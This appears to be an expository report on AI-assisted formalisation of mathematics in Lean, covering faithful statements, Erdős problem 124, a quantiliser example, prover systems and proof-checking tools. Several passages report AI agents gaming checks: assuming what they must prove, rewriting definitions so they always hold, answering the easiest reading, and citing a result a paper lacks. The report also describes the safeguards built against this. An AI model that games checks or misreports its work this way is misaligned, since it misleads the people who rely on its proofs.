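*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about a large collection of mathematical statements in Lean, gives a small example. A contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, and required the coefficient of $x^i$ to be odd for every natural number $i$. But in Lean, $x^2 + x + 1$ also has a coefficient for $x^3$, which is 0 and therefore even. No polynomial satisfied the definition, so every theorem about such polynomials was vacuously true. The corrected definition requires odd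 coefficients only for $i$ up to the polynomial's degree.

A statement is faithful if it expresses what its author meant. People and other software have to check this, and the best-known case shows that checking can be hard even for a one-line problem.

### Erdős problem 124

Alexeev writes in *Formalization of Erdős problems* that he started Harmonic's prover Aristotle on several open problems one night in November 2025. By morning, it had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean.

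The problem concerns sets of bases $d$ for which the values of $1/(d-1)$ add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether, for every such set, all sufficiently large numbers are sums of powers of its bases, using each power of each base at most once. For example, 14 is 3 + 4 + 7.

This is easy if 1 counts as a power of every base. List all the powers in increasing order: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. By a result known as Brown's criterion, every whole number is a sum of terms from such a list if no term is more than 1 above the total of the terms before it. Take any term $x$. For each base $d$, the powers of $d$ below $x$ add up to at least $(x-1)/(d-1)$. Over all the bases, the total is therefore at least

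$$(x-1)\sum_d \frac{1}{d-1} \ge x-1,$$

which is what the criterion requires.

In 1996, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked a harder question, which excludes the 1s and requires the bases to have no common factor. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then starts at 3, so the argument above fails at the first term. Erdős restated the problem in two collections in 1997 and changed the conditions, perhaps without noticing how much easier this made it.

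Harmonic's co-founder said after the proof that mathematical superintelligence was getting closer "by the minute", according to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. On the Lean community's chat, Nguyễn (2025) asked in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the Lean statement was right. Thomas Bloom then explained that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem, and that the AI had solved the easier one.

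Comparing the Lean file with Bloom's website would not have settled this, because the website followed the 1997 wording. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. The Lean statement also had an extra assumption that nobody intended, though Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now lists the two versions as separate theorems and credits Alexeev and Aristotle with the easier one. A conjecture in agent foundations may also exist in several versions across blog posts and comments, and there is usually nobody like Bloom to choose between them.

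### How statements go wrong

| Fault | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| An easier version of the problem | Allowing the 1s in problem 124 | A very short proof of an old problem; a mismatch with the original source |
| An extra assumption that does the work | Assuming that an error term vanishes when the proof should show it | The assumption has no counterpart in the written account |
| A vacuous theorem | A theorem about polynomials that cannot exist | A prover derives a contradiction from the assumptions, or nobody can give an example that satisfies them |
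| A definition that an agent changed to ease the proof | A condition rewritten so that it always holds | The definition differs from a saved copy |
| A missing assumption | Forgetting to exclude zero | A prover finds a trivial counterexample |

A missing assumption is usually the least harmful mistake, because a prover can expose it. In 1994, two mathematicians refuted Erdős problem 56 with a counterexample in which one parameter was 212. When Alexeev tried to formalise their work, the prover Aristotle found a trivial counterexample with a parameter of about 2, which showed that the problem as written was missing an assumption.

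Faults that make a theorem easier are more dangerous because the prover succeeds. An agent that keeps editing until Lean accepts its code can introduce one without trying to cheat. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to write that a function sends every loop in a region to a loop that can shrink to a point. Its final version compiled but did not refer to the original loop, so a path that stays in one place always satisfied it.

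Contributors to the DeepMind collection have fixed 291 unfaithful statements. About 48% misrepresented the source, for example by dropping a hypothesis or using the wrong quantifier. Another 35% overlooked how Lean represents numbers and operations. For example, Lean's natural numbers include 0, and subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0. Unstated conventions in the source caused 8%, and errors in the source caused about 5%. A careful reader who knows Lean could therefore catch most of them, but catching those in the last two groups also requires knowledge of the subject.

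### A procedure for writing statements

1. **Write a short account.** A person lists the definitions and claims in ordinary mathematical language, without proofs or motivation, and notes every difference from the source.
2. **Write a target file.** This Lean file contains the same definitions and claims, with `sorry` in place of each proof. The prover works in a separate file, so that a program can later compare its solution with the target.
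3. **Add sanity-check lemmas.** These are small facts that should hold if a definition is right. They might give an object that satisfies the definition, one that does not, or the answer in a known case. It pays to prove them before the main theorem.
4. **Find a second reader.** Someone who didn't write the file explains each Lean definition in plain words, and only then compares the explanation with the short account.

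A proposal on Manifund to mechanise AI safety research includes the first three steps. Other projects already use parts of the procedure. *LeanMarathon* (2026), for example, describes a system that takes a paper and a separate file of target statements. A target that someone else has already published is even better. OpenAI used the DeepMind collection's existing statement for its Navier–Stokes proof, with only technical changes, so readers didn't have to wonder whether the company had adjusted the problem to suit its solution.

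The DeepMind collection also relies heavily on sanity checks. Its 2,144 test statements and 608 basic facts about new definitions make up 36% of the collection. AlphaProof tries to prove and disprove the statements, which mainly helps find faulty ones. People who know both Lean and the subject review every contribution.

A single reader is not enough to check a formal statement. One textbook statement in *Beyond Compilation* concerns a group of matrices, in which every matrix has an inverse. The agent wrote that any nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. This is false in mathlib, which gives a matrix without an inverse the "inverse" 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the assumptions but does not contain the identity. Three human reviewers graded the statement's faithfulness at 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

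### A worked example: the quantiliser

An AI system told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash, because nobody told it that crashes are bad. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) uses this example to introduce Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, a design for an agent that tries to do well without going to extremes. The agent starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the choices a human trader might make. It ranks the actions by utility, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks at random from what it kept.

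Let $p(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantiliser chooses it. The quantiliser keeps at most $p(a)$ of each action and then divides by $q$ to make the probabilities add up to 1, so $Q(a) \le p(a)/q$. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is a cost that the utility function leaves out, we can multiply both sides by $c(a)$ and add up over all the actions:

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac1q \sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

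The quantiliser's expected cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times the base cost. With $q = 0.01$ and a base cost of 0.001, it is at most 0.1. The argument fails for negative costs, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality.

The bound is useful only if the base cost is small. *When to Use Quantilization* gives the intuition that people may forget to penalise some possible failures, but should not overlook the mistakes they often make themselves.

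#### A definition that is too strict

Here is a natural first attempt in Lean, with rational numbers (ℚ) and one sanity-check lemma:

```lean
def IsQuantiliser {A : Type*} (p U : A → ℚ) (q : ℚ) (Q : A → ℚ) : Prop :=
  ∃ S : Finset A, (∀ a ∈ S, ∀ b, b ∉ S → U b ≤ U a) ∧ ∑ a ∈ S, p a = q ∧
    (∀ a ∈ S, Q a = p a / q) ∧ (∀ a, a ∉ S → Q a = 0)

theorem has_example :
    ∃ Q, IsQuantiliser (fun _ : Fin 3 => 1/3) ![3, 2, 1] (1/2) Q := by
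  sorry
```

The definition requires a set S of best actions whose total probability is exactly q. With ten equally likely actions and q = 1/2, the best five form such a set. A prover can also correctly prove the cost bound from this definition.

The lemma `has_example` tests the definition on three equally likely actions with utilities 3, 2 and 1, again with q = 1/2. A set of these actions can only have probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so no set has probability 1/2. No quantiliser exists, then, and the cost bound is vacuous here. We could also prove that the quantiliser's cost is negative. Because `has_example` is false, nobody can replace its `sorry` with a proof, and a prover that tries to disprove it will succeed, which reveals the fault in the definition.

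#### The corrected target file

To fix the definition, we allow the quantiliser to split an action. It keeps the whole 1/3 of the best action and 1/6 of the second, which makes 1/2 in total. Dividing by 1/2 gives probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. In Lean, it is simpler to describe the result than the cutting:

```lean
structure IsQuantiliser {A : Type*} [Fintype A]
    (p U : A → ℚ) (q : ℚ) (Q : A → ℚ) : Prop where
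  nonneg : ∀ a, 0 ≤ Q a
  total : ∑ a, Q a = 1
  cap : ∀ a, Q a ≤ p a / q
  best_first : ∀ a b, U b < U a → 0 < Q b → Q a = p a / q

theorem cost_bound {A : Type*} [Fintype A] (p U c Q : A → ℚ) (q : ℚ)
    (hc : ∀ a, 0 ≤ c a) (h : IsQuantiliser p U q Q) :
    ∑ a, Q a * c a ≤ (∑ a, p a * c a) / q := by
  sorry

theorem three_actions (Q : Fin 3 → ℚ) :
    IsQuantiliser (fun _ => 1/3) ![3, 2, 1] (1/2) Q ↔ Q = ![2/3, 1/3, 0] := by
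  sorry
```

Under the condition `best_first`, an action can have positive probability only if every better action has the maximum probability `cap` allows. The lemma `three_actions` states that the probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0 meet the definition and that no others do.

The second half of that claim also matters, because without `best_first` the base distribution itself would count as a quantiliser, and so would a distribution that favours the worst actions. `cost_bound` would still hold, since its proof uses only `cap` and not the utilities. The main theorem therefore cannot show whether the definition captures the idea of choosing good actions, but `three_actions` can. A fuller target file would also include a lemma that a quantiliser exists for every finite base distribution and every q with 0 < q ≤ 1.

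### How often machine-written statements are faithful

*Safe* (2025) reported on an attempt to translate individual steps of mathematical solutions into Lean. About 70% of the 43,652 steps produced valid Lean, and GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak judge, judged 81% of those to match the original. Overall, about 57% of the steps produced valid Lean that was judged to match.

*Beyond Compilation* reports a more careful test on 227 statements from four university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search mathlib and read Lean's error messages, produced Lean that compiled for 87.2% of the statements. Two language models accepted the translations as faithful for only 57.7% of the 227. People reviewed all 67 rejected translations and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so about a quarter of the statements had translations that compiled but had the wrong meaning. They also reviewed a sample of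 the accepted translations and confirmed that about 96% were faithful.

Lean's error messages helped the agent write statements that compile more than they helped it write faithful ones. For GPT-5.2 without other tools, the messages raised the number of valid statements from 54 to 203 and the number of faithful ones from 45 to 127. When the agent could see error messages, 83% of its results were faithful after one or two steps, but only 12% were after 19 to 24 steps. A statement that took many attempts to compile therefore deserves an especially careful reading.

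Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a single attempt without tools, and the judge, GPT-5.2, accepted 83% of each model's translations. Zhang and colleagues had Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review the 54 rejected translations, and the reviewers found real errors in only four. They attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge, and some of the textbook statements were themselves faulty. This probably understates the error rate, because nobody reviewed the accepted translations, Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

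The main limitation for alignment theory is that these were familiar theorems about existing mathlib concepts. The GPT-5.2 agent was instructed not to invent definitions. Evidence about new definitions is scarcer. *MechAlign* (2026) lists earlier human-labeled collections, and the one that covers graduate-level statements and definitions has only 200 examples.

### Asking the author

Some translations are neither faithful nor unfaithful because the original has several reasonable meanings. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) labels such cases "not decidable". The original's author could say which meaning they intended, but a stronger model would not help.

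*PaperFormalizer*, which found the false results in its developers' paper on extreme events, does this systematically. One agent splits the paper into definitions, assumptions and results, and records which depend on which. Another checks that each item matches the paper, has exactly one sensible reading and is true. If the context settles the reading, the agent records it as an explicit assumption, which the author can change. If not, the system stops and asks. After these checks, agents write the statements in Lean with `sorry` in place of the proofs, then write the proofs. A model from a different company plans the Lean work and acts as a second reviewer.

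The author answers in ordinary mathematical notation and doesn't need to know Lean. The system also needs the author's approval for any repair that would substantially change a main result. A false theorem can usually be repaired in many ways, and the repair that changes the statement least may remove the part the author cared about most.

The system recorded 94 readings for the paper on extreme events, which has seven results. While writing the Lean statements, agents ran into four more questions that only the authors could answer. One was whether a certain constant may depend on the sample size, the kind of detail that made the Lean version of the regression theorem so weak. The finished development has about 26,000 lines.

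In one of the developers' two other papers, all 12 results were proved in Lean as printed. In the other, 15 of 29 results needed some revision, and the system refuted two that it could not repair without giving up the claim. The developers do not report how many of the recorded readings were wrong, or how many ambiguities the system missed. They recommend running the system without the author only for a first pass.

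Ninety-four readings for seven results is a lot for a paper its authors considered finished. An informal proposal about corrigibility or logical counterfactuals would probably raise more questions, and sometimes its author won't have an answer yet. It would be useful to find that out before attempting a proof.

### Who should write the statements

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that a person should check the short statement and leave the long proof to the kernel, and warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof "is worse than no proof at all". How much work this saves depends on the combined length of the statement and every definition it relies on.

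Yanahama and Sannai (2026) built a tool, *Lean Atlas*, that counts these definitions. It starts from a theorem's statement and traces everything that could affect its meaning, skipping anything that appears only in proofs. The main theorem of one project, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, depends on 1,963 of the project's declarations, but a person has to read only five of them. In a cryptography project with many definitions of its own, one theorem depends on 25 declarations, of which a person has to read 18. These counts assume that mathlib's definitions are right, and they don't reflect that some declarations take much longer to read than others.

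When a statement is short and its proof long, it is practical for a person to write the whole target file by hand. Logical induction, with its fifty pages of proofs, is a good candidate. The quantiliser's definition, by contrast, has four conditions, and the proof of the cost bound takes a few lines, so a prover saves almost no work and most of the benefit of using Lean comes from the sanity checks.

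People also make mistakes when they write formal statements by hand. An audit of 100 statements from the DeepMind collection found at least 14 unfaithful ones, although people had reviewed them all. Only three of the 14 made the claim weaker than intended. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand and now mostly use AI tools. Alexeev thinks mathematicians are especially prone to small slips in Lean because they are not used to it. For routine statements about concepts already in mathlib, the best current models may well be more accurate than a theorist who is new to Lean.

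New definitions are different, because the author often has to decide what they mean while writing them. It makes sense for the author to write the short account and choose the test cases, and for a model to draft the Lean. If the draft has to allow for splitting an action and the account doesn't mention it, the author should correct the account too.

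## Getting a proof from an AI system

Once the target file is ready, every `sorry` in it needs a proof. People use AI systems to write these proofs in three main ways and often switch between them during a project.

One way is to get a proof in ordinary prose and then formalise it. This suits questions that still need a new idea, or whose proofs may depend on papers that nobody has formalised in Lean. Alexeev and Dustin Mixon did this for Erdős problem 707, finishing the mathematics before they had ChatGPT write the Lean proof.

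Another way is to give the target file to a single agent, which writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. This works well when the statement is fixed and somebody knows roughly how the proof goes, or when the proof is short enough to find by trial and error.

Many agents can divide the work on a textbook or a very long paper, with some planning, some writing proofs and some reviewing them. Most results in agent foundations are too short to need this, though the fifty pages of proofs for logical induction might justify it.

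### One lemma, from sketch to proof

The quantiliser's cost bound is a simple enough example to follow from start to finish. The quantiliser chooses each action with probability Q(a), which is at most p(a)/q, and the theorem is that its expected cost is at most 1/q times the base cost.

Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026), in *Ax-Prover*, describe a Lean agent that begins by outlining the argument in words. It then writes each step as a `have`, a claim inside the proof, and puts a `sorry` after it. For the cost bound, the result might look like this:

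```lean
  have each : ∀ a, Q a * c a ≤ p a / q * c a := by
    sorry
  have total : ∑ a, Q a * c a ≤ ∑ a, p a / q * c a := by
    sorry
  have pull : ∑ a, p a / q * c a = (∑ a, p a * c a) / q := by
    sorry
  exact total.trans_eq pull
```

Lean accepts this outline with a warning. The last line combines the inequality `total` with the equation `pull`, so the outline already shows that these claims are enough to prove the theorem.

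mathlib has a lemma for each of the first two claims. The third looks like ordinary algebra, so the agent tries `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities:

```lean
  have pull : ∑ a, p a / q * c a = (∑ a, p a * c a) / q := by
    ring
```

This doesn't compile, because `ring` has no rule for moving a division inside a sum. The agent reads the error, searches mathlib for a fact about dividing a sum, and finds `Finset.sum_div`. After that step the two sides match term by term, and `ring` can deal with each term:

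```lean
  have each : ∀ a, Q a * c a ≤ p a / q * c a := fun a =>
    mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_right (h.cap a) (hc a)
  have total : ∑ a, Q a * c a ≤ ∑ a, p a / q * c a :=
    Finset.sum_le_sum fun a _ => each a
  have pull : ∑ a, p a / q * c a = (∑ a, p a * c a) / q := by
    rw [Finset.sum_div]
    exact Finset.sum_congr rfl fun a _ => by ring
  exact total.trans_eq pull
```

A model that relies on memory instead of searching may use a name that has since changed in mathlib. Breen and colleagues saw this with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained specifically for Lean. It cited a square-root lemma that mathlib had replaced about two months before the model came out.

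Harder theorems take many more rounds. On a set of difficult competition problems, Ax-Prover used its tools about 100 times per problem, mostly to edit the file and read Lean's messages.

### Aletheia and 700 Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia works in prose. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for mistakes, and a reviser corrects them. These steps repeat until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a preset limit.

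The separate verifier helps because a model often detects flaws in a finished proof that it missed while writing it. Feng and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. The verifier also lets Aletheia report that it couldn't solve a problem. On one set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, but over 82% of those solutions were correct.

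In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what was left at each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Solutions that Aletheia returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Solutions that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
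| Correct under some reading of the problem | 63 |
| Correct under the intended reading | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

The graders found fundamental flaws in 137 of the 200 solutions, so the verifier was wrong about two-thirds of them. Another 50 were correct but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Of the remaining 13, eight were already in the literature. The later of the two papers reclassifies one more as already in the literature, leaving four new solutions. The team's experts thought that none of the four would make a research paper.

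The team spent less time checking the proofs than finding out whether each solution was already published and whether it addressed the right problem. At one point they mistakenly counted nine new solutions instead of five. Some of the confusion was avoidable. Nobody had given Aletheia the website's conventions, and it mixed up different standard meanings of technical terms. A theorist who uses a word like "policy" or "environment" in a special sense should put the definition in the prompt.

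*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems for formal mathematics, advises against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in published papers and some of the 700 problems weren't really open. The graders also looked only at what Aletheia returned, so nobody knows whether it rejected any correct proofs. Aletheia's base model was substantially weaker than the one DeepMind had by January 2026.

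Aletheia did better on a question that experts had already made precise. Computer scientists were studying robust Markov decision processes, in which an agent must plan well even if its model of the environment is slightly wrong. Their proof that a certain planning method was fast depended on an unproven claim about numbers. The number theorist Carlo Pagano proved enough of the claim for their purpose, and Aletheia then found a different argument that gave a better bound than any other person or system had achieved. Alignment theorists who reduce a question about agents to a lemma in ordinary mathematics could use a prover in the same way.

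When Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo were proving inequalities about networks, Aletheia suggested the overall strategy and they worked out the rigorous proof.

### One agent and a project manager

*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025) describes working with a single Lean agent. A researcher at Galois, a software verification company, used Claude Code to mechanise a 2009 paper on concurrent programs, whose processes run at the same time and share data.

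The researcher first tried models trained to prove individual Lean theorems, but none of them helped much. Besides proving theorems, the project required working out which concepts the theory needed, expressing them in Lean, splitting theorems into lemmas, and finding out why something had failed. These jobs affect each other. For example, one theorem turned out to be false because of an unsuitable data type, and changing the type meant rewriting definitions and proofs throughout the project.

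Claude Code could attempt all five jobs, but the researcher still managed the work. The agent wrote a plan, and the researcher told it which stage to start, had it write statements with `sorry` in place of proofs before attempting the proofs, and reviewed the results. About halfway through the plan, this had produced 2,535 lines of Lean, almost none of it written by hand.

Using the agent probably took longer than doing the work by hand. The agent usually made progress after a few corrections, but a few conceptual mistakes caused no error messages and took a long time to fix. The agent wrote these mistakes into code comments and later relied on those comments, and an expert had to correct the result. The researcher also trusted the theorems more than the definitions, since Lean had checked only the theorems.

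Newer models need much less managing once the statements exist. In a November 2026 test, Claude Code with Opus 5 completed 218 of 341 Lean tasks without help (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, *AutoformBench* (2026)). But expert mathematicians had written every statement in advance, and the serious mistakes at Galois occurred in that part of the work.

### Thousands of agents

In March 2026, researchers at Meta and their colleagues announced that AI agents had formalised a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, more than 500 pages long, in one week. The 30,000 agents ran Claude Opus 4.5 and wrote 130,000 lines of Lean (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026, *Automatic Textbook Formalization*). *Beyond the Library* (2026) puts the cost at $100,000 for about 340 target theorems, or roughly $300 each. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that a team of human experts would have cost at least as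 much.

Their next system, AutoformBot, worked on 26 textbooks and produced about 500,000 lines of code. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, whose agents are organised like the staff of a software company. One agent reads the book and works out which results depend on which. Each worker agent takes a statement and edits its own copy of the code, and reviewer agents decide whether to merge the changes into the main version. When a task fails, another agent studies the attempt and writes advice that the next worker must read before starting.

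Workers repeatedly found ways around the checks, such as assuming what they were supposed to prove, and reviewers had to learn to spot this. The planning agent also repeatedly got worse as its conversation grew longer, which Rammal and colleagues call "LLM fatigue". They found that new agents with narrow tasks did better than one that had been running for a long time.

A reader's notes on *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* give the success rate as 2,855 of 4,007 target statements, or 71%. Language models judged whether the statements were faithful, so the true rate could be lower. The agents also worked on most of the books separately, so the formalizations of two books may define the same concept in incompatible ways.

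AI provers now also formalise results from research papers. *From Solvers to Research* reports that LeanMarathon formalised seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems in three runs that its developers call autonomous. Anthropic published a formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026.

### New definitions and thin libraries

Most Lean provers were trained on mathlib and competition problems, but a theorem about agents may use definitions that appear in neither. In a paper that first appeared in October 2025, Breen and colleagues tested how provers handle unfamiliar definitions by comparing four systems on competition problems, textbook exercises in abstract algebra and 134 problems in quantum theory. The quantum problems came with their own definitions because mathlib lacks terms such as "observable".

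| Problems | Ax-Prover | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Kimina-Prover | Claude Sonnet 4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 51% | 28% | 31% | 5% |
| Abstract algebra | 64% | 24% | 13% | 8% |
| Quantum theory | 96% | 61% | 57% | 40% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover are specialised Lean models, while Ax-Prover gives a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4, access to Lean and a search tool. Breen and colleagues argue that the specialised models did worse than Ax-Prover because they had been trained on so little outside competition mathematics. In one quantum problem, for example, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 misread what a definition provided.

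The scores support this only weakly. Ax-Prover could read error messages and correct its proof for up to 25 minutes, while the other systems had to write each proof in one attempt. The exception is Kimina's competition score, which comes from its training and averages 68 tries per problem. The specialised models also did better on quantum theory than on competition problems, despite the unfamiliar definitions, probably because many of the quantum problems have proofs of ten lines or fewer. The clearest comparison is between Claude Sonnet 4 with and without the tools.

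AutoformBench is a much harder test of how well agents prove theorems when the library is thin. Its 341 tasks come from 24 advanced sources, mostly university courses, and Arnal and colleagues deliberately chose theorems that mathlib doesn't cover. Each agent gets a Lean statement and the textbook proof, has to build whatever is missing from the library, and can spend up to $200 per task.

GPT-6 Astra solved 281 of the tasks, or 82%. In the same setup, Opus 5 solved 211, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 201, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much cheaper model, solved 180. No model solved the remaining 59. Astra introduced new definitions in 73% of its solutions, and 94% of its proof code was in supporting lemmas and definitions rather than the requested proofs. Success depended heavily on the amount of missing material and little on the field of mathematics.

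AI systems need feedback from Lean to do well. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 of 230 tasks when it could run its code and revise it, but only 6 when it had to answer in one go. A theorist who pastes a statement into a chat window and asks for a Lean proof may therefore greatly underestimate what the same model can do.

In a further comparison, Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the textbook proof and 200 without it. Arnal and colleagues attribute the small difference to how much mathematics the models already know. This is less encouraging for alignment theory, because a model will not have seen a proof of a new theorem about agents, and a written argument is likely to matter much more. In the 500-hour learning-theory project, a detailed plan made failures far less common.

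AutoformBench is therefore good evidence that sparse library coverage no longer rules out a project, at least with the strongest model. It is weaker evidence about new definitions, because its concepts are standard even when mathlib lacks them. There seems to be no large test on theories absent from the models' training data.

An agent formalizing a logic textbook can get even a standard definition wrong. To prove that everything has some property, logicians prove it for an arbitrary object y, about which they have assumed nothing. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), the agent's first version of this rule left out the restriction on y. From the assumption that y is even, the faulty rule lets you conclude that every number is even. Lean accepted the definition because it allows users to define unsound logics. Someone defining a new logic for agents would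 need to prove its soundness as a sanity-check lemma.

### Formal or prose

Kevin Buzzard is teaching computers to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*. His October 2025 blog post, "Formal or not formal", compares formal and prose proofs. His case for formal proofs is that a single hallucination can break an entire mathematical argument. A long proof that is 95% correct may be worthless, and a reader cannot easily tell which 5% is wrong.

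Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems supports him, since its verifier checked every solution in prose and still passed 137 flawed ones. OpenAI's withdrawn First Proof answer is another example.

But prose has since been the more successful way to find proofs. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture began as a prose argument, as did many of OpenAI's later results. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists a case closer to agent foundations, a 1981 question in mathematical logic that Gemini Deep Think answered in the negative, though the survey presents its entries as claims, not a definitive count. Even some specialists in formal mathematics have switched to informal reasoning. In *mathematical superintelligence*, a researcher at Mistral AI describes making this move after a PhD on AI for formal mathematics.

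A model that writes proofs in prose can use any published theorem, while one that writes only in Lean must first formalize whatever it needs that the libraries lack. This is one reason Feng and colleagues chose prose for the Erdős problems. They add that checking a solution in Lean would not have shown whether it was new or whether it answered the question Erdős had in mind.

These successes are compatible with Buzzard's argument, which is mainly about when to believe a proof. A theorist can search for a proof in prose and still check it in Lean before building on it. This is more practical now that mechanising a proof takes less effort. For Navier–Stokes, mechanising the proof took only a fraction of the time spent finding it.

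### When a run stalls or changes the problem

An agent can spend a lot of money without making progress. At Galois, Claude Code fairly often hit an error and kept trying nearly the same fix. Slides for a talk on *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* call this a "Frontal Assault". They also describe "Infrastructure Panic", in which an agent gives up as soon as it finds something missing from the library.

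Clear instructions can reduce the second problem. For example, the AutoformBench prompt specifies that building missing theory is part of the task. Persistence also explains most of the difference in results between Claude Code and the test's standard setup, both running Opus 5. In 18 of the 20 tasks that only Claude Code solved, the standard setup had followed the same mathematical approach but stopped too early.

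Rerunning the agent unchanged rarely helps. Arnal and colleagues ran two models three times each on 72 tasks, and each model got the same result every time on 69 of them. It is usually better to change the plan, supply a missing lemma, or check whether the statement is false. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) found in *The Agentic Researcher* that agents are especially likely to stay on an unproductive path when the research plan lacks detail. They have the agent keep a written report so that a person can read it during the run and redirect the agent.

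A run that changes the problem is harder to notice, because the agent appears to succeed. Aletheia tends to answer the easiest reading of a question, even when an expert would immediately see that nobody meant it. A surprisingly short proof is a warning sign, as with Erdős problem 124. So is a proof whose hardest step comes from a citation. In one solution, Aletheia attributed a "classical result" to a real 1976 paper that doesn't contain it.

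When an agent works in Lean, the software can prevent some of these changes. *M2F* describes a system that first writes all the statements, then freezes them while agents work on the proofs, and keeps an edit only if Lean reports an improvement. An agent in such a system can't weaken a theorem to finish its proof, but it also can't fix a statement that was wrong from the start.

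## Checking a machine-made proof before relying on it

Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Nobody can read that much code. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof advertised as verified in Lean: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

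Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports how Alpöge's proof was checked. The statement uses mathlib's one-line definition of the hypothesis, which Alpöge did not write. Dozens of people compiled the code, and Andrew Sutherland at MIT rebuilt it in isolation and got a result that matched theirs byte for byte. The tool Comparator confirmed that the code proves the intended statement. All the available kernels accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland put the chance of an error at approximately zero.

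A theorist with a forty-line proof about quantilisers can run the same checks in far less time.

### Compiling, `sorry` and axioms

First, build the project from a clean copy. This catches unfinished proofs and anything that worked only because of leftover files on the author's machine. It can still miss a `sorry` in a lemma that the main theorem uses:

```lean
theorem shaky : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry

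theorem main_result : 2 + 2 = 5 ∧ 1 = 1 := ⟨shaky, rfl⟩

#print axioms main_result
-- 'main_result' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Lean's editor puts blue double check marks next to `main_result` because its proof is complete if we accept `shaky`. The problem shows up in the axiom list, which should contain nothing except `propext` (statements that imply each other are equal), `Quot.sound` (equivalent objects can be treated as equal) and `Classical.choice` (the axiom of choice).

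An extra axiom often means that the proof relies on compiled code for a calculation. Compiled code is much faster than the kernel, but we then have to trust Lean's compiler too. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits showed how this can fail in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, its staff found that the compiled version of one of Lean's text functions gave a different answer from the function's logical definition. They used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, and the extra axiom appeared in the proof's list of axioms. Lean's developers fixed the most urgent part within about three hours and the rest within five days.

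An agent writing a Lean version of Dobriban's counterexample could easily resort to compiled code to handle its thousand numerical ranges. According to Lean's manual, external checkers can't check proofs that rely on compiled code, so it is worth telling the agent in advance not to use it.

### Comparing the proof with the target file

The axiom list doesn't reveal whether an agent has changed the theorem. For that, Lean's *Comparator* takes the trusted target file, here called Challenge, and the agent's file, called Solution. The settings for the quantiliser example might look like this:

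```json
{
    "challenge_module": "Challenge",
    "solution_module": "Solution",
    "theorem_names": ["cost_bound", "three_actions"],
    "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
    "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

Comparator builds each file in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the computer, and exports the results in a simple format. It then compares the listed theorems and every definition their statements use, checks the axioms, and runs the exported proofs through the kernel. The last setting adds a second kernel, nanoda.

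Suppose an agent deletes the `best_first` condition from the definition of a quantiliser. The file still compiles with the same axioms, but Comparator rejects it because the edited definition differs from the original. It would also reject a version of `cost_bound` with an extra assumption.

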